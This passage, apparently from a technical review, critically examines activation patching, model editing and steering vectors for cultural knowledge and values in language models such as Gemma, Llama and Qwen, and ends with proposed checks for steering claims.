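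Steering Gemma towards Turkey produced dances and recipes from neighbouring countries. Shafran and colleagues did not test cultural concepts, but their approach suggests a possible reason. "Turkish" may be one direction among foods and another among dances, so an average over many subjects blurs both. However, a steering vector from questions about names also worked on other subjects, so at least part of the signal is shared. Calculating the Turkish direction separately for food, names and laws and comparing the results would show how large that part is.

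## Using a location to change the model

Someone who wants a model to give better advice about Indonesian customs has to decide where in the network to intervene, and the layer where patching or probing found the strongest signal may not be the best choice. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) studied factual knowledge and found that knowing where a model carries a fact doesn't tell you which layer to edit.

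### Tracing a fact and editing it

The paper compared the results of causal tracing with those of editing methods such as ROME. Causal tracing is the kind of patching that adds noise to the prompt and then restores internal states. ROME changes the weights at a chosen layer so that the model gives a new answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

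The researchers checked this by predicting edit success in two ways, once from the edited layer alone and once from both the layer and the tracing effect. If tracing were informative, the second prediction would explain more of the variation in success. They concluded that tracing doesn't indicate which layer to edit.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information at another. Suppose the MLP in layer 10 raises the score of "mahjong" by 4 points. Restoring its output brings the answer back, so tracing identifies layer 10. But each layer adds to the residual stream, so rewriting the MLP in layer 20 to raise "yutnori" by 6 points also changes the answer, even if layer 20 didn't contribute to the original answer.

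*Does Localization Inform Editing?* argues that if tracing and editing test different things, a successful edit at a location is no evidence that the model stored the fact there. Tracing can still show where a model carries information in an ordinary run.

These results may not apply fully to culture, because editing a single fact differs from steering, which adds the same vector on every prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, patching and steering from stated context worked at roughly the same layers, and fine-tuning the modules with many culture neurons harmed cultural knowledge the most. The Cultural Embeddings study steered at every layer with a loaded SAE, so it did not need to choose a single layer.

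### Choosing the layer by patching

*YaPO* used patching to decide which layer to steer. It patched activations from questions that named Egypt or Morocco into the same questions without the country, and chose layer 15 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B. It then steered at that layer in each model for all fifteen cultures in its dataset, which covers five languages.

Their steering vector *v* changes the strengths of SAE features instead of changing the model's vector *a* directly:

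*a*′ = Dec(ReLU(Enc(*a*) + λ*v*)) + (*a* − Dec(Enc(*a*)))

Enc and Dec are the SAE's encoder and decoder, and λ scales *v*. If three features have strengths of 0, 2 and 5, and λ*v* is (1, 0, −6), the new strengths are 1, 2 and 0. The last bracket adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the model is unchanged when *v* is zero.

The researchers learned *v* from pairs of answers, adjusting it to make the culturally correct answer more likely relative to the other one. They compared this with a learned vector that doesn't use an SAE and with two methods that simply average differences. The table averages the paper's Gemma-2-2B results across the fifteen cultures. A language model scored the open-ended answers out of 10.

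| Method | Multiple choice, country stated | Multiple choice, country unstated | Open-ended, country unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.3% | 23.2% | 4.67 |
| Average difference | 41.4% | 32.7% | 2.61 |
| Average difference in SAE features | 39.3% | 30.7% | 4.74 |
| Learned vector | 33.3% | 27.5% | 4.91 |
| Learned SAE vector | 43.3% | 36.0% | 4.88 |

The learned SAE vector scored best on multiple choice and about the same as the ordinary learned vector on open-ended questions. *YaPO* says the SAE vector consistently closes the gap between prompts that state the country and prompts that don't. But on these averages, the multiple-choice gap stays at about 7 points, because steering raised both scores by about 13 points. If the vector mainly supplied the missing country, it should help much less when the prompt already names the country. Some of the gain may come from learning what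 a correct answer looks like in this dataset, whose answers Gemini wrote.

The paper's summary score for open-ended answers is hard to trust. It is meant to reward models that do well whether or not the prompt states the country. In English, the learned SAE vector scored far higher than the unsteered model (2.84 compared with 1.26), even though the steered answers were rated lower both when the prompt stated the country (6.72 compared with 6.91) and when it didn't (6.00 compared with 6.27).

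The results also give little support for using patching to choose the layer to steer. When the prompt did not name the country, accuracy rose only from 12.6% to 14.0% for Morocco, one of the two countries used to choose the layer, but from 37.0% to 68.2% for Nepal, which was not used. Steering at several layers would show whether layer 15 was a good choice for either country.

The advantage of the learned SAE vector didn't carry over to the larger model. On Arabic multiple-choice questions that didn't name a country, Gemma-2-9B scored 21.8% unsteered and 22.6% with this vector, while the other methods scored between 21.9% and 23.7%. The researchers tuned the steering strength for the two averaging methods at this size but not for the learned ones, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned methods.

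### Steering along two axes of national values

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to steer values instead of knowledge. They used the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two axes based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers the importance of God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride and authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression and covers economic security, happiness, homosexuality, petitions and trust in other people.

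Models often refuse survey questions or give neutral answers, so the researchers turned the survey topics into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. The model's position is the probability it assigns to the secular or self-expressive option, divided by the total probability of both options and averaged over the scenarios.

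To build a steering vector for an axis, Dang and colleagues ran each training scenario once with each option attached and averaged the differences between the internal vectors. The scenarios named no country. They then steered at each layer in turn and kept the four layers where steering changed the answers most: 16 to 19 in Qwen-3-4B, 8, 9, 11 and 12 in Llama-3.2-3B, and 12 to 15 in Gemma-3-4B.

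The search only found the layers where a push has the largest effect, but they take this as a sign that information about cultural values is concentrated there.

For each country, they used only the training scenarios to pick the steering strength that brought the model closest to the country's position on the map. They combined steering with a prompt that uses the country's average survey answers to describe a person from there. The table gives the model's distance from the country's real position, averaged over Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, and its accuracy on Global-MMLU, a test of general and cultural knowledge.

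| Model | Distance, unsteered | Distance, prompt only | Distance, prompt and vector | Global-MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 73.4% → 70.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 58.5% → 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 60.8% → 53.6% |

The improvement in Qwen is large. In Gemma, adding the vector to the prompt gave worse results than the prompt alone for Denmark (1.63 compared with 1.19) and Vietnam (1.67 compared with 1.18). Most of Gemma's loss on Global-MMLU came from the prompt, which alone lowered accuracy to 56.2%.

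The researchers supplied India's position when they chose the strength, and the survey answers came from the prompt, so reaching that position doesn't show that the model used what it had learned about India. Some of those answers also look wrong. The prompts describe the Danish persona as "not very happy" and the Mexican one as "not at all happy", but both countries usually report high happiness in surveys, so the scale may have been reversed.

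The scenarios only partly match the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their answers were significantly related for six of the ten topics. For one of the six, trust, the correlation was negative, so people who expressed more trust in the survey tended to choose the trusting option less often in the scenarios.

### How moving one value moves another

Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues measure this with an entanglement ratio:

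*E* = |unintended shift| / |intended shift|

If steering moves a model 1 unit towards secular values and 0.8 units towards self-expression, *E* is 0.8. With the vector alone, *E* was 0.72 in Llama, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.81 in Qwen. Adding the prompt lowered these values to 0.53, 0.73 and 0.74.

The researchers note that the axes are also correlated across real countries, with a coefficient of 0.474, and suggest that the models mirror this. But the coefficient and the models' ratios measure different things. With both axes on a standard scale, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country 1 unit higher on one axis is, on average, 0.474 units higher on the other. The models' ratios are well above that. *E* also ignores direction, so a shift opposite to the human pattern counts the same as one that follows it.

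The vector may not work as described. According to the formula, a positive strength should push a model towards self-expression. At a strength of 0.2, Llama instead moved towards survival in all three domains, by 0.17 to 0.26. Qwen's shifts in workplace and legal scenarios nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall shift of −0.0013 on the intended axis. *E* would be enormous here because its denominator is almost zero. Either a sign is reversed somewhere in the paper or the vector does something other than its construction implies.

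General disruption could explain part of the entanglement. The unsteered models strongly favoured the secular and self-expressive options, so anything that made them less certain would pull their probabilities towards 50%. That would move them along both axes and closer to less extreme countries. Steering with a negative strength reversed the shift, which counts against this explanation. The paper reports no test with random vectors, which would test the explanation more directly.

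The entanglement may also arise because the vectors for the two axes share a large "liberal rather than conservative" component. Measuring the cosine between the vectors, removing the shared component and steering again would show how much of the entanglement it explains.

### Language vectors in a cultural quiz

In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering a model towards a language also improves its cultural knowledge. The task, part of the SemEval series of language-processing competitions, used questions in the style of BLEnD. For each language, the researchers averaged the model's vectors over 1,000 sentences from FLORES, a collection of translated texts, and subtracted the average for the other languages.

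The system uses Qwen2.5-72B and layer 26 because this combination did best on the competition's development questions. It scored 86.96% on multiple choice and came seventh of 17 teams, while the winner scored 96.78%. Most of the system's score comes from the model and the prompt, because steering raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points for any language-region pair and lowered it for some. Averaged over regions, the gain was less than half a point.

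The best layer also changed with the task. In later tests of the same model, it was layer 2 or 3 for multiple choice and layer 7 or 8 for short answers, depending on the prompt. With gains this small, the differences between layers may be mostly noise.

Language vectors are a poor fit for this task. North and South Korea share one vector, and Spain, Mexico and Ecuador share another. Where FLORES lacked a suitable variety, the researchers used substitutes, including odd ones such as Malay for Chinese speakers in Singapore and Kabyle, a Berber language, for Arabic speakers in Algeria.

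Unlike the other two steering studies, this one included a control with random vectors of the same length. Their effects stayed near zero, while the effects of language vectors varied more and included some clear losses. However, Al Ghussin and colleagues averaged the effects of four random vectors before comparing them with the effect of one language vector. Averaging four independent results halves their spread, so the random effects would look smaller even if both kinds of vector behaved identically. Plotting each random vector's effect separately would fix this.

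### Why steering fails on some inputs

Steering can improve results on average while making them worse for many inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested average-difference vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions, on topics such as whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. Steering pushed about a third of the test questions in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

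Two measurements of the training data predicted which datasets would steer well. The first, directional agreement, is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Suppose two questions have the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with each. Steering with the average would move both questions along the first coordinate but not the second, where their answers differ most.

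The second is how well the steering direction separates the two kinds of answer. Braun projects all the vectors onto that direction and computes:

*d*′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, *d*′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 2 instead, *d*′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Datasets with higher agreement and higher *d*′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

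How well a trained classifier separates the answers is less informative about steering. The classifiers found directions that separated the two groups almost perfectly, even for datasets where steering worked badly. But Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 vectors used for training, which have 4,096 coordinates each, so it is as uninformative as a probe's accuracy on its training names.

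Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun compared seven ways of building the vectors, including explicit instructions and worked examples, and none was consistently best. Vectors built in different ways for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they worked about equally well on average. A successful steering vector therefore doesn't have to be the model's only direction for a concept.

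Researchers could check both measures before steering towards a culture, because both come from data they already collect to build a steering vector. Low agreement would be a sign that one vector won't suit every subject. The measures are less useful for single questions, because different ways of building the vector failed on different questions. The evidence comes from one older model and doesn't include cultural tasks.

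### When a patch wakes an unused pathway

Even when changing a direction reliably changes the answer, the model may not use that direction in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues describe one way this can happen, the subspace illusion, in which a patch works by activating a normally dormant pathway.

A hypothetical model has two relevant coordinates. The first is 1 for China and −1 for South Korea, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both countries, but raising it to 1 would cause a later layer to output "mahjong". The model's actual choice of game depends on other components.

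| State | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| China prompt | 1 | 0 | mahjong |
| South Korea prompt | −1 | 0 | yutnori |
| South Korea prompt, both coordinates copied from China | 1 | 0 | yutnori |
| South Korea prompt, only the direction (1, 1) copied from China | 0 | 1 | mahjong |

Copying both coordinates doesn't change the answer, because no later layer uses the only coordinate that changes. Suppose the researcher instead patches only the direction (1, 1). The sum of the coordinates is 1 for China and −1 for South Korea, so the patch raises the sum by 2, adding 1 to each coordinate. The countries differ only in the first coordinate, but the patch also changes the second, which never varies in ordinary runs. This flips the answer, so the direction looks like the place where the model distinguishes the two countries.

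A search for the direction that best changes the answer can easily find such a combination, because it selects for any change in the output. Searches like the one Trinley and colleagues ran for pronouns therefore carry this risk. As a first check, the researcher can compare the patch with a copy of the whole vector. A patch that works only when it leaves out part of the vector is suspicious. The researcher can also check whether the patched values occur in ordinary runs. In the example, the second coordinate takes a value of 1, which no ordinary prompt produces.

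Steering can activate the dormant pathway more directly by adding (0, 1), which is like forcing up neuron B in the gift example.

### Checks for a steering claim

A steering vector should beat random vectors of equal length, tested at the same layer and strength. With 100 random vectors, the researcher can count how many do as well as the cultural one. Beating a vector for something unrelated, such as formal writing, is a harder test.

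The next check is to test each culture's vector on questions about the other cultures. A Turkish vector should help with Turkish questions more than it helps with Syrian or French ones, and more than the Syrian and French vectors help with Turkish questions. If every vector helps with every culture's questions, the gain probably comes from following the test format or avoiding the default answer.

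Tests on unrelated tasks show whether steering has damaged the model, but multiple-choice tests can miss the damage. In *YaPO*, average-difference vectors left accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, within about 0.7 points of the unsteered 57.58%. The same method cut the scores for open-ended cultural answers by 44%. Researchers should therefore test ordinary writing as well as multiple-choice answers.

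Stereotyping needs a separate check, using ratings by people from the country and questions where the well-known association with that country is the wrong answer. On questions about values, the steered model's answers should vary as much as those of survey participants, because a model could match India's average position while giving every simulated Indian the same opinions.

Researchers should steer at many layers and report all the results, choosing the best layer on one set of questions and scoring it on another. If they also measured the patching effect at each layer, they could repeat the comparison from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* for culture. They would predict the steering gain from the layer alone, then add the patching effect and see whether the prediction improves on new questions. Patching would be a useful guide to where to steer if it did; otherwise, it would be better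 to choose by trying each layer directly.
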